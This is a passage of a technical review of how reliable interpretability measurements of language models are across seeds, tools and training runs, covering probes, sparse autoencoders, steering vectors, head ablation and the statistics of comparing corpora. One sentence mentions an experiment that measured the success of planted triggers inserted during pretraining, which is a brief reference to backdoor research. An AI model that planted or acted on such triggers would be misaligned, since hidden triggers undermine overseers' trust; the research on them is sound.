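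This standard may be too strict for language models. A model that encodes thousands of concepts could represent toxicity cleanly along its own direction, yet that direction would explain little of the total variance. For a single property, R²_rev cannot exceed the share of variance along the activations' leading direction. A low score therefore doesn't rule out that a concept is represented linearly, though comparing it with an untrained network's score could still be informative.

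They also train a probe on images in one visual style and test it on images in another, a diagnostic that carries over to text more easily. Reblitz-Richardson's test on an unfamiliar kind of sentence pair is similar. For toxicity, researchers could fit a probe to insults from one forum and test it on abuse that uses different vocabulary.

### What changes after accuracy levels off?

In OLMo-2 1B, probes for the single loaded word averaged about 94% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed near 95% for the next 32,000 steps. The representation may have stopped changing, or the probes may have been too close to their maximum accuracy to detect further changes. This limit could also hide a difference in how two corpora affect the representation.

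Reblitz-Richardson proposed a measure called fragility to deal with this. After fitting a probe, the researcher adds random noise to the test activations and increases it until accuracy drops below 60%. The critical noise σ* is the lowest level in a fixed series at which this happens:

σ* = min{σ : accuracy on h + ε < 0.6}, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here h is the activation vector, and ε has standard deviation σ in every dimension. A low σ* means that the representation is fragile.

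Suppose, for simplicity, that every test text lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at the same distance m from it. Only noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the classification, so the probe classifies a text correctly with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 0.6 when σ is about 4m. The critical noise σ* can therefore keep rising after accuracy reaches 100%, as long as the two groups of texts keep moving apart. But doubling every activation also doubles both m and σ*, even though the arrangement of the texts hasn't changed.

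That problem explained most of the result. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which looked like a large change that had not shown up in accuracy. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size, the values were 13.8 and 15.0, so there was hardly any trend. Deeper layers had also appeared seven times as robust as early ones at step 36,000, but rescaling reduced that ratio to about two, because activations in the last layers are roughly eight times as large as in the first. The corrected fragility measurements therefore give little reason to think that a major change in this stretch of pretraining failed to show up in accuracy.

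Fragility may still distinguish models with similar probe accuracy, but the evidence comes from fine-tuning. Reblitz-Richardson trained low-rank adapters on the step-1,000 checkpoint, using either fables and fairy tales, repeated maxims such as "Stealing is wrong", or Darwin's writing. Probe accuracy was 74% to 75% after all three. With activation size controlled, critical noise was 1.37 for the maxims and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two corpora. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between maxims and fables ran from 0.01 to 0.91. It barely excludes zero and doesn't account for variation between fine-tuning runs.

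The split between training and test data also affects the reading. For the context-dependent moral pairs, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis with four random splits into 160 training pairs and 40 test pairs. Average accuracy reached 70% at step 4,000 with two of the splits and at step 7,000 with the other two. The model, checkpoints and sentences were the same each time, so the 3,000-step difference comes entirely from the measurement.

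### Two dictionaries for the same model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labelled texts, but their random seed adds another source of chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted pairs of SAEs to the same activations in the same order, changing only the SAEs' initial weights. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Features are numbered arbitrarily, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors led to the same match and both cosines were at least 0.7.

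SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the same MLP block of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. If a team fits one SAE to each of two models and finds that 70% of the features don't match, the mismatch may therefore be due entirely to the instability of SAEs. McCann's average cosine of over 0.9 between SAEs from separately trained Pythia models is more surprising in light of these results, although smaller dictionaries tend to agree better.

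Chance doesn't explain the shared features. As with McCann's SAEs, a dictionary of random directions would match far less closely. Its best cosine similarity with a given feature would be roughly √(2 ln N / d) for N features in d dimensions, or about 0.16 for the Pythia 160M SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with different seeds and found that about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. They call these features orphans. Many orphans had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted well where it would fire. The feature it was matched with in another SAE fired on characters inside longer words. So a convincing interpretation of a feature doesn't show that a second SAE would find the same one.

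The overlap fell when the SAE had more features or used more of them at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older ReLU design, which penalises total feature activation, agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most strongly active features. Earlier studies found over 90% agreement for small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, so the 30% figure doesn't hold for every dictionary.

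Agreement can also be artificially high. Paulo and Belrose discuss an earlier project that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. They later learned that the SAEs it used had all started from the same random seed, so the matches probably result partly from that shared starting point. A shared seed could also inflate agreement between SAEs fitted to successive checkpoints of one pretraining run.

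### Does more data make the features reproducible?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens of activations. Even with 5 million, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million, but individual features needed far more data. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE. Scores for how well a written description predicts when a feature fires didn't rise consistently with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less. Good reconstruction and good descriptions therefore don't show that an SAE's features are reproducible.

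Ghosh and colleagues also work out when more data would make two dictionaries converge. Both SAEs must optimise the same objective, training must reach the best solution to that objective, and that solution must be unique apart from the numbering of the features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to an objective with many local optima. If they are right, training on more activations may not be enough, because two SAEs can still reach different optima.

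Other researchers have replied that the instability matters less than it seems. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and others, who found that SAE features span similar spaces even across language models. They also cite Gerasimov and others, who found that the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and clustered in subspaces that reappeared across seeds. On this view, SAEs trained from different seeds learn different axes for the same subspace.

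A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same pair rotated by 60 degrees, (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). The best one-to-one matching gives two cosines of 0.5, so both features count as orphans, yet each pair spans the whole plane.

This reply supports comparisons between subspaces, but not the claim that the corpus produced one particular feature. It may also help little in research on pretraining data, which often concerns rare material. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the features that fired least often tended to be missing from SAEs trained with other seeds, although some of the missing features fired frequently. A feature for an unusual kind of abuse is therefore more likely than most to be missing from a second dictionary trained on the same model.

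Seed agreement also doesn't show that a feature came from the language model's training. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on copies of Pythia with random weights, and the features often scored as well on interpretability as those from the trained models. Fitting two SAEs to an untrained copy would show how much agreement the architecture and input text can produce without any training of the language model. The text also gives activations structure, so the passages with the highest values along any direction may have something in common. Scoring a dictionary of random directions would test this. If they score about as well as the SAE's directions, the structure lies in the activations rather than in the directions the SAE learned.

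### When steering moves the model the wrong way

Steering has the advantage of testing whether a direction affects the output, but an average effect can hide many failures. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model already fine-tuned as an assistant. For each of 250 questions, Braun subtracted the activations for the answer that doesn't show the behaviour from those for the answer that does, then averaged these differences to get the vector. Braun then tested whether adding the vector raised the score of the matching answer relative to the other one on 500 new questions.

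On average, steering moved the model towards the intended answer, but on about a third of the test questions it pushed the model towards the opposite one. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. A vector that shifted answers at random would also push the wrong way about half the time, so for the worst behaviours steering did no better than chance.

One predictor of where steering fails is how closely the individual activation differences align with their average, the steering vector. If all the differences have length L and their average cosine with the vector is c, the vector's length is cL, because the components in other directions cancel. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector, which suggests an average cosine of around 0.5. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, which suggests an average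 cosine below 0.25, so no single direction represents these behaviours well.

The other predictor is separability along the steering direction, which Braun measures as the distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the spread within the groups. When the groups overlapped, steering was weaker and less reliable. Braun also fitted classifiers that separated the groups completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This doesn't show that the model keeps the behaviours distinct, because with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups it was fitted to.

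Braun then varied the prompts by adding instructions, solved examples or both, and by including or omitting the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour from different types of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' evil vectors similarly depended on the type of text. But the average effects of Braun's vectors were similar, and no type of prompt was clearly best. For many pairs of prompt types, the effects on the 36 behaviours had a correlation above 0.8. The effects on individual questions agreed much less and were sometimes in opposite directions. A behaviour's average steerability therefore seems to be a more stable measurement than the vector's direction or its effect on one prompt.

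A steering vector can stay nearly the same when it is extracted again with more questions of the same type, yet still be an unreliable description of the behaviour. When prompts contained instructions but no answer, vectors from ten questions had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with those from 500, but they steered no better than vectors that needed far more data to stabilise.

All of these results come from one assistant answering multiple-choice questions, so the failure rates may not apply to models straight after pretraining, but the same checks can be used on those models. A team comparing two corpora could report the share of prompts on which steering backfires in the model trained on each, and use several types of prompt, since a single type might suit one model better.

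### Random heads that raised accuracy ninefold

To show that particular attention heads form a circuit, researchers often set those heads' outputs to zero and check whether the model loses the ability in question. Removing any heads might do some damage, so for comparison they also remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. The results can also vary with which random heads they pick, and in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found a case where this choice mattered a great deal.

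Xu tested induction on 2,000 sequences of random tokens, and Pythia 1B continued 4.05% of them correctly. After Xu removed the 11 heads with the clearest induction pattern, the model got none right. But when Xu removed randomly chosen heads instead, accuracy rose to 36.05%.

Taken at face value, this would suggest the model contains heads that strongly suppress induction. Xu repeated the control with eight other random choices, keeping the trained model the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models.

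| Model | No heads removed | Induction heads removed | Random heads, original choice | Random heads, mean of eight others | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 0.00 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 0.65–28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.75–1.95 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 0.00 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.85–15.60 |

The standard deviation across the eight choices for Pythia 1B was 8.2 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 2.9 points and isn't clearly above the original 4.05%. Xu looked for heads that explained the jump to 36%, but removing the candidates on their own didn't reproduce the jump.

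The main finding holds despite this problem. If the induction heads were no different from random heads, they would still give the lowest accuracy of the ten sets one time in ten, so the Pythia 1B result alone is weak evidence. But they also gave the lowest accuracy in the other two models, and the probability of this happening by chance in all three is about one in a thousand.

Xu recommends testing at least five random sets of heads when the control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate when the effect is small. But a single set can have a small effect by chance. If the first control for Pythia 1B had given 4%, researchers following this rule would have had no reason to run the others and would have missed the range from below 1% to 36%. Testing more sets requires no training, so there is little reason to stop at one.

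Testing more random control sets on one model can't show whether another training run would give the same result, though. Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, with different seeds, on a task that requires recalling a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. Removing the four heads identified in a second run, all in the last two layers, had almost no effect on the first model. In the second run's model, removing either set cut accuracy from 53% to about 26%.

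### Adding up the two kinds of variance

We can write a single measurement as

T = μ + R + E,

where μ is the average for a given corpus and training recipe, R is how far this training run's true value lies from that average, and E is the error that the tool adds. R covers everything that varies between runs of the same recipe, from the seed to numerical differences between types of GPU. E covers the split of the probe data, the SAE's seed or the choice of prompts. If R and E are independent, their variances add up:

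Var(T) = σ²_run + σ²_tool.

With n training runs and m independent repetitions of the measurement on each, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_run / n + σ²_tool / (nm).

Repeating the measurement increases m, which shrinks only the second term.

Reblitz-Richardson's four splits give a realistic value for the tool's variation. At step 36,000, accuracy on the context-dependent moral pairs was 76.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points across the splits. All four splits used the same training run, so they provide no estimate of σ_run. If we assume 4 points for illustration, a single probe on a single run has a standard error of √(16 + 9) = 5 points. The table shows how the standard error changes with more repetitions. Its last column gives the standard error that a researcher would typically calculate from the spread of the available results, treating them as independent.

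| Design | True standard error | Calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one probe | 5.0 | not available |
| One run, four probes | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| One run, 100 probes | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Four runs, one probe each | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All 100 probes in the third design read the same weights, so they share the same R. Averaging them removes nearly all of E but leaves R unchanged. The calculated error is much too small because the spread between the probes doesn't reflect R.

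The consequences are worse when a team compares two corpora. Suppose it trains one model on each, fits 100 probes to each model and finds a difference of 4 points. The calculated standard error is about 0.4 points, so the difference appears to be more than nine standard errors. The true standard error is 5.7 points, so a difference of 4 could easily occur even if the corpora had the same effect. Using the same data splits for both models can cancel some of the tool's error, but it doesn't reduce R.

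Measuring σ_run requires separately trained models. In this example, if a researcher fits four probes to each of many runs, the variance between the runs' averages should be about 16 + 9/4 = 18.25. The variance within runs gives σ²_tool = 9, and subtracting a quarter of that leaves σ²_run = 16. With only one run, there is no variance between averages, so the 3.0 points reported for OLMo-2 describe only the spread of four measurements of one model. A second model trained with the same recipe could fall well outside that spread.

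## How many training runs does a claim about internals need?

How many training runs researchers need depends on what they want to compare. The most detailed study of this problem concerns post-training, where reruns take little compute, but its statistical results also apply to pretraining.

### Comparing a change with the rerun band

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internals differ more before and after fine-tuning than they do between two fine-tuning runs. (This is not the team that traced induction heads to training documents.) They trained a low-rank adapter for Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of function calling, in which the model writes instructions for other software. They repeated the 29-step training with new seeds.

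They compared the models through a co-activation graph, which records which features tend to be active together. Two SAEs, both trained on the base model alone, decompose the residual stream at layers 14 and 22 for the last token of 500 text prompts. The weight of the edge between feature i at layer 14 and feature j at layer 22 is

w_ij = average over prompts of z_i · z_j,

where z is a feature's activation, and only the 2,000 largest products for each prompt count. The graph E consists of the 10,000 edges with the largest weights. The displacement between two models with graphs E and E′ is

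D = 1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|.

A displacement of 0.06 means that about 310 of the 10,000 edges have been replaced. The rerun band is the range of displacements between reruns of the same recipe, and a run lies outside it if its displacement from the base model is larger than any in the band. The table also covers DPO and a reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, which rewarded the model for correct function calls.

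| Model and training | Between reruns | From base model | Runs outside band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
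| Qwen, GRPO | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly moved the graph beyond its band, but the distance between two fine-tuned models was still more than half their distance from the base model. DPO's change was at the edge of its band, and GRPO's was within its own. Chen and colleagues still detected the change from supervised fine-tuning after replacing the SAEs with random directions, so that result didn't depend on the trained dictionary. However, they scored this test against the GRPO band rather than the one for supervised fine-tuning.

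Training can have a consistent effect even when a result falls inside the band. If two reruns change the same edge in the same way, that edge adds nothing to the distance between them. The share of one run's changes that recur in another is therefore about 1 − D_rerun/(2D_base), where D_rerun and D_base are the average displacements between reruns and from the base. This share is about 70% for supervised fine-tuning and about half for DPO at 29 steps. If DPO had scattered the models at random around the base, two runs would have shared almost none of their changes. The shared half could be a real effect of DPO or edges so close to the 10,000-edge cutoff that almost any disturbance changes them. The team has released the graphs, so other researchers could check.

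A band also covers only the kinds of variation that the reruns include. The DPO runs in the table all saw the training data in the same order. When the team trained four more for 29 steps, reshuffling the data each time, none of them lay outside their own band.

All of this evidence is from post-training. Every run started from the same base model, so the same SAEs could be applied to all of them. A pretraining study would need a band for a measure that can be compared across separately trained models, such as CKA or probe accuracy. The width of these bands also doesn't show how much pretraining runs vary.

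### A result that depended on the GPU

Chen and colleagues first reported that DPO's separation from its band grew with training. None of the four runs lay outside the band at 12 steps, two did at 29 and all four did at 60. The team later discovered that it had built the base model's graph on one type of GPU and the DPO graphs on other types. Rebuilding the base graph on a newer type, with the same weights, code and prompts, moved it by 0.037, about the distance between two reruns. Low-precision arithmetic probably gives slightly different results on each type, which reorders edges near the cutoff. When every graph was built on the same type of GPU, three runs lay outside the band at 12 steps, one at 29 and three at 60. The team withdrew its claim about training length, but its result for supervised fine-tuning held.

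Extra training runs don't correct for hardware differences between the groups being compared. If a team processes all the models from one corpus on one cluster and all the models from the other corpus on another, every run in a group shares the same hardware effect, and the team can't distinguish it from an effect of the corpus. The team can avoid this by assigning training runs to clusters at random and taking all its internal measurements on one type of GPU.

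### Why four reruns give at best p = 1/5

The main fine-tuned Qwen model lay 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. Converting this into a p-value requires knowing the shape of the distribution of distances, and four runs are too few to determine it. Chen and colleagues instead worked out what they could conclude from the band without assuming a shape.

Their null hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes the graph no more than a rerun does, so the base model behaves like one more rerun. With k reruns, there are then k + 1 interchangeable models. Call a model the odd one out if it lies further from each of the others than any of those others lie from one another. Two models, A and C, can't both be the odd one out. If A is, then A lies further from any third model G than C does. If C is, then C lies further from G than A does, which contradicts the first statement.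 At most one of the k + 1 models can therefore be the odd one out, and each is equally likely to be, so the probability that it is the base model is at most

p = 1/(k + 1).

Four reruns therefore give a p-value of 1/5 at best, however far away the base model lies. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all outside the band. The six distances between four reruns don't count as separate evidence, because they all come from the same four runs. The team later trained 20 reruns of supervised fine-tuning, and all 20 lay outside the band, which gives p ≤ 1/21. Comparing only one chosen run with the band gives a weaker bound of 1/k.

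The null hypothesis is debatable because it treats the base model as another rerun, even though every run started from that model. The team describes this as a modelling choice.

### Several runs on each of two corpora

A pretraining study usually compares two corpora, and it can train several models on each. This takes far fewer runs than comparing reruns with a single base model. Suppose a team trains n₁ models on one corpus and n₂ on the other, then measures probe accuracy in each. If the corpora have the same effect, the corpus labels are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the runs into groups of n₁ and n₂ is equally likely. There are (n₁ + n₂)!/(n₁! n₂!) ways, and in at most two of them does every model in one group score higher than every model in the other. The chance of complete separation is therefore at most

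p = 2 n₁! n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!.

| Runs per corpus | Ways to divide the runs | Chance of complete separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 20 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 70 | 1/35 |
| 5 | 252 | 1/126 |

With equal numbers of runs on each corpus, a team therefore needs at least four per corpus to reach p < 0.05 without further assumptions. Three per corpus can reach p = 1/20 if the team states in advance which corpus should score higher. Chen and colleagues applied the same bound to four supervised fine-tuning runs and four DPO runs, each 29 steps long. The two ranges of displacement didn't overlap, which gives p = 1/35, although the team calculated this only after seeing the results.

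Unequal groups use runs less efficiently. A team that reuses one existing model as its baseline would need 39 new runs on the other corpus to reach p = 0.05. With four runs per corpus, a single pair of runs from different corpora in the wrong order raises p to 4/70, or 0.057, which is above the 0.05 threshold. With five runs per corpus, two pairs can be in the wrong order and p is still 0.032. One failed run, like either of the two outliers among the PolyPythias models, could therefore hide a real difference in a small study.

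These probabilities apply to one measurement that the team chose in advance. A team that compares 35 internal measurements in the same eight models should expect one complete separation by chance.

A t-test can give a smaller p-value from the same runs, but it assumes that results are normally distributed across seeds. Suppose three models trained on one corpus have probe accuracies of 77%, 79% and 80%, and three trained on another have 82%, 84% and 85%. The t-test gives p = 0.016, whereas the permutation bound is 0.1. The difference comes entirely from assuming normality, and three runs per group are too few to check that assumption.

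### How large an effect can a few runs detect?

These bounds show the smallest p-value a design can reach, but not its power, which is the probability that it detects a real effect. If the measurement has standard deviation σ across runs and the true difference between corpora is Δ, an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 takes roughly

n ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 (σ/Δ)²

runs on each corpus. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, the 0.84 from the desired power, and the factor of 2 from the variation in both groups. This is too optimistic for small n, because the team also has to estimate σ. The last column of the table allows for that.

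| True difference | Runs per corpus, rough formula | Runs per corpus, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 63 | 64 |
| 1σ | 16 | 17 |
| 2σ | 4 | 6 |
| 3σ | 2 | 4 |

The gender-bias scores from MultiBERTs range from 0.1 to 0.7, which suggests a σ of around 0.15, since 25 draws from a normal distribution usually span about four standard deviations. The average drop of 0.162 after continued training on swapped pronouns was therefore about 1σ. A team that trained separate models for each condition would need about 17 per condition to reliably detect a drop of this size.

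For the toxicity probes of Li and colleagues, σ is unknown. The average gain in accuracy was about one percentage point. Detecting a gain of that size would take six runs per data mix if σ were half a point, and 17 if it were a full point.

How a team distributes its runs also matters. Li and colleagues trained twelve models, two on each of six data mixes. If they compared only the two pairs at the extremes, a difference would have to exceed 4.3σ to be statistically significant. If accuracy rises steadily with the share of 4chan data, fitting a line through all twelve models lowers this threshold to 1.9σ. Training six models at each extreme would lower it to 1.3σ, but would miss a pattern like the one in their steering results, where toxicity fell and then rose again.

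Small studies are equally weak evidence that a corpus makes no difference. With four runs on each corpus, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.7σ on either side of the measured difference. A measured difference of zero would therefore be compatible with a true effect as large as the one in MultiBERTs.

### Why prompts and probe folds don't count as runs

We can express the problem with fitting many probes to one model as an effective number of readings. If r = σ²_run/(σ²_run + σ²_tool), then m readings of one run are worth

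m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent readings, each from its own run. In the previous section's example r is 16/25, or 0.64, so 100 probes are worth about 1.6 readings.

The same applies to cross-validation folds, attention heads and checkpoints from one run. A p-value that treats any of these as independent runs will usually be much too small. The simplest remedy is to average the readings from each run, then test those averages.

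Prompts need a further correction when every model gets the same ones, because an unusual set of prompts affects all the runs together. For n runs and m prompts, the variance of the average score is

σ²_run/n + σ²_prompt/m + σ²_rest/(nm),

where the last term covers differences in how individual runs respond to individual prompts. Adding runs doesn't reduce the second term, and adding prompts doesn't reduce the first.

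To account for both, Sellam and colleagues introduced the multi-bootstrap alongside MultiBERTs in 2021. It randomly samples both the trained seeds and the test items with replacement, then recalculates the difference between conditions on that sample. After about a thousand repetitions, the spread of the recalculated differences indicates the uncertainty from both sources. The method also works for measurements that aren't simple averages, such as the correlation behind the gender-bias score, where it showed how much the choice of occupations mattered.

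The multi-bootstrap can't make up for having too few training runs. With one seed, every sample contains the same model, so the estimated variation between runs is zero. With n seeds, the estimated standard error due to seeds is √((n − 1)/n) times what it should be. That makes it 29% too small for two seeds and 18% too small for three, but only 2% too small for 25.

### A grammar effect that changed sign

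Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found an effect whose direction depended on the seed. They trained models on sequences of interleaved brackets for 500 steps before ordinary pretraining. Earlier researchers had reported that this kind of warm-up improves a model's grammar, and attributed its other benefits to that improvement.

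For most settings, the team trained one model with the brackets and one without. It repeated the comparison with three seeds for models with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on 21 billion tokens, mostly from the web. The grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one.

| Seed | Grammar score without brackets | Effect of brackets on grammar | Effect on average of ten other benchmarks |
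|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| 2 | 80.2 | +0.1 | +1.9 |
| 3 | 81.3 | +0.9 | +1.7 |

With only the first seed, the team might have concluded that brackets slightly harm grammar, and with only the third, that they help. The average effect on grammar is 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 1.8. For the other benchmarks, the same six models give an interval of about 1.5 to 2.1, so three seeds were plenty for measuring that effect but far too few for grammar. If the true effect on grammar were 0.2 points, detecting it reliably would take more than 50 pairs of runs, at about 2,300 GPU-hours per pair.

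The grammar effect was also unstable within runs. In six of twelve combinations of model size and data mix, the estimate from the final checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

These are behavioural scores, but internal measurements could be just as unstable, so researchers need to estimate σ for each one they plan to use.

### Does it help to pair runs by seed?

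For each seed, Yamaguchi and colleagues started both models from the same initial weights and used the same order of pretraining data. Researchers can then calculate the effect within each pair and average over pairs. If ρ is the correlation between paired runs' scores across seeds, the variance of the difference within a pair is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

Pairing cuts the number of runs a team needs by a factor of five when ρ = 0.8, but does not reduce it when ρ = 0.

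Pairing seems to have helped with the grammar scores. Models trained with brackets scored 79.4, 80.3 and 82.2, rising from seed to seed along with the scores of the models trained without them. The standard error of the effect is about 0.35 points when calculated from pairs, but 0.95 if we ignore the pairing. Three pairs are too few to establish a correlation, though, and there was little sign in Yang and Park's small transformers that sharing initial weights or data order has a consistent effect.

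Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same run. When Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model twice with the same seed and the same batches on the same machine, the two runs matched exactly for five steps and then diverged. Changing the corpus also changes the contents of the batches, unless the team, like Minder and colleagues, masks text instead of deleting it.

Pairing takes no extra compute, but it can weaken the statistical test. A paired permutation test can only swap the two labels within each pair, so its smallest possible p-value with n pairs is 2/2ⁿ, reached when all the pairs differ in the same direction. That is 1/8 for four pairs, compared with 1/35 for four unpaired runs on each corpus, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs. A paired t-test also has fewer degrees of freedom than an unpaired one, so it needs a larger effect relative to its standard error. The team should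 choose between the paired and unpaired analyses before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the more favourable one.

### Can researchers afford this many runs?

The main objection to repeated pretraining is the compute it takes. Four runs on each of two corpora would take about 160,000 GPU-hours at the size Tice and colleagues used. Eight of the 3-billion-parameter runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues would take about 9,100 GPU-hours.

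Training smaller models is one way to reduce this. Researchers can already use the 50 PolyPythias runs to estimate σ for an internal measurement without training any models, then calculate how many runs a data intervention would need at that size. But some effects may appear only in larger models, as Minder and colleagues suspect for moral dilemmas. The variation between seeds may also change with size, so σ from a 410-million-parameter model is only a rough guide for a model with 7 billion parameters.

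Late branching keeps the larger model but repeats only part of its training. A team trains one model most of the way, then continues from that checkpoint several times on each of two data mixes, with a new data order each time. If each branch covers the last 10% of training, the shared training and eight branches together take as much compute as 1.7 full runs. The branches also start with the same coordinates, which makes their directions and features easier to compare, at least until they diverge.

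However, all eight branches share the same early training, so they probably vary less than full runs do. The experiment also can't show whether the new data would have had a different effect on a model with another early history. The same limit applies to the rerun bands of Chen and colleagues, since all the Qwen runs branch from a single pretrained model. Sellam and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing to train all 25 of their pretrained models on text with swapped pronouns. A compromise would be to train a few branches from each of three or four early histories and count the histories as the independent runs.

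Branching late in pretraining also can't show how a representation first forms if it forms before the branch. OLMo-3 already had working persona vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, so a branch in the last tenth could test only whether new data changes them.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, instead put ten experiments into one run, in which they retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments modified 1.8% of the tokens. In one, they added texts about invented entities and, every 1,000 steps, adjusted how often these appeared based on how well the model had learned the facts. In another, they inserted benchmark questions with their answers. Questions that appeared four times raised the model's scores by about one percentage point, and questions that appeared 144 times raised them by 19.

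Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings. The experiments could still have influenced one another. To test for this before the full run, Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training existing checkpoints on the experimental data, and found the interactions negligible. They measured outcomes such as accuracy, memorisation and the success of planted triggers. Experiments might affect one another's internal measurements more, because features share dimensions in the residual stream and a new feature could shift the directions of others.

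For some questions, a single run of this kind contains many independent comparisons. If researchers randomly choose which invented facts appear often and which rarely, they can compare hundreds of facts within one model. The result applies to that training run, but chance differences between facts largely average out. This doesn't work for a broad concept like toxicity, because each run has only one overall share of toxic text, so a comparison between corpora has only one run for each.

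Researchers could combine this approach with repeated runs. With eight runs, a team can test up to seven small data interventions by including each one in four runs and leaving it out of the other four, arranged so that any two interventions appear together in exactly two runs. This gives every intervention a comparison of four runs against four, using the compute normally needed for one such comparison. The team has to assume that the interventions barely interact, since an interaction between two of them could look like the effect of a third. The other interventions may also add to the spread within each group, which makes complete separation less likely. Each comparison has a 1/35 chance of a false separation, so the chance of at least one among the seven could be as high as 20%, and any intervention that appears to work would need a second set of runs.

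## Does a measured internal difference matter for what the model does?

With enough training runs, researchers can show that two corpora lead to different internal representations, but the difference may not affect anything the models do. It may also show up in tests only after someone trains the models on a new task. To find out which, researchers have to change the representations directly and see whether behaviour changes.

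### Similar losses, unequal generalisation

Yang and Park pretrained their 278 transformers on an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with a position on a map. The training text describes relations between cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identifies each city by a number and never gives its coordinates, so a model has to infer the map. Each model has six layers, and Yang and Park treat the activations after the fifth layer as the model's representation of a city.

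They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the signed angle between the line joining the first two of four cities and the line joining the last two. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities come from the Americas or all four from the rest of the world. The test mixes the two groups, so a model needs one map that places both correctly relative to each other. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct. Random guessing scores 6%, and always giving the most common angle scores 10%.

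The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 runs reached 30%. Median accuracy on angles within one group was 89%, and many models that did well there failed the mixed test. Choosing models by pretraining loss would have helped little, since the 10% of runs with the lowest loss included only two of those 15.

Across 43 randomly chosen models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy, more than the fine-tuning seed did.

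### Supplying the true map

To test whether the representation causes the difference, Yang and Park first converted each city's true coordinates into a vector and added it to the residual stream of some models during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. When they gave each city some other city's coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 17%. Both versions gave every city its own consistent vector, so the benefit came from the correct geometry.

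This shows that a correct map is enough for the task. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because these networks got the coordinates from the added vectors rather than learning the map themselves. When the team removed the vectors at test time, accuracy fell to chance or below.

### Copying activations or copying outputs

The next experiment used only what models had learned from text. Yang and Park took one of the best runs as a teacher and trained two poor runs to imitate its layer-five activations on ordinary pretraining text, minimising

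‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖².

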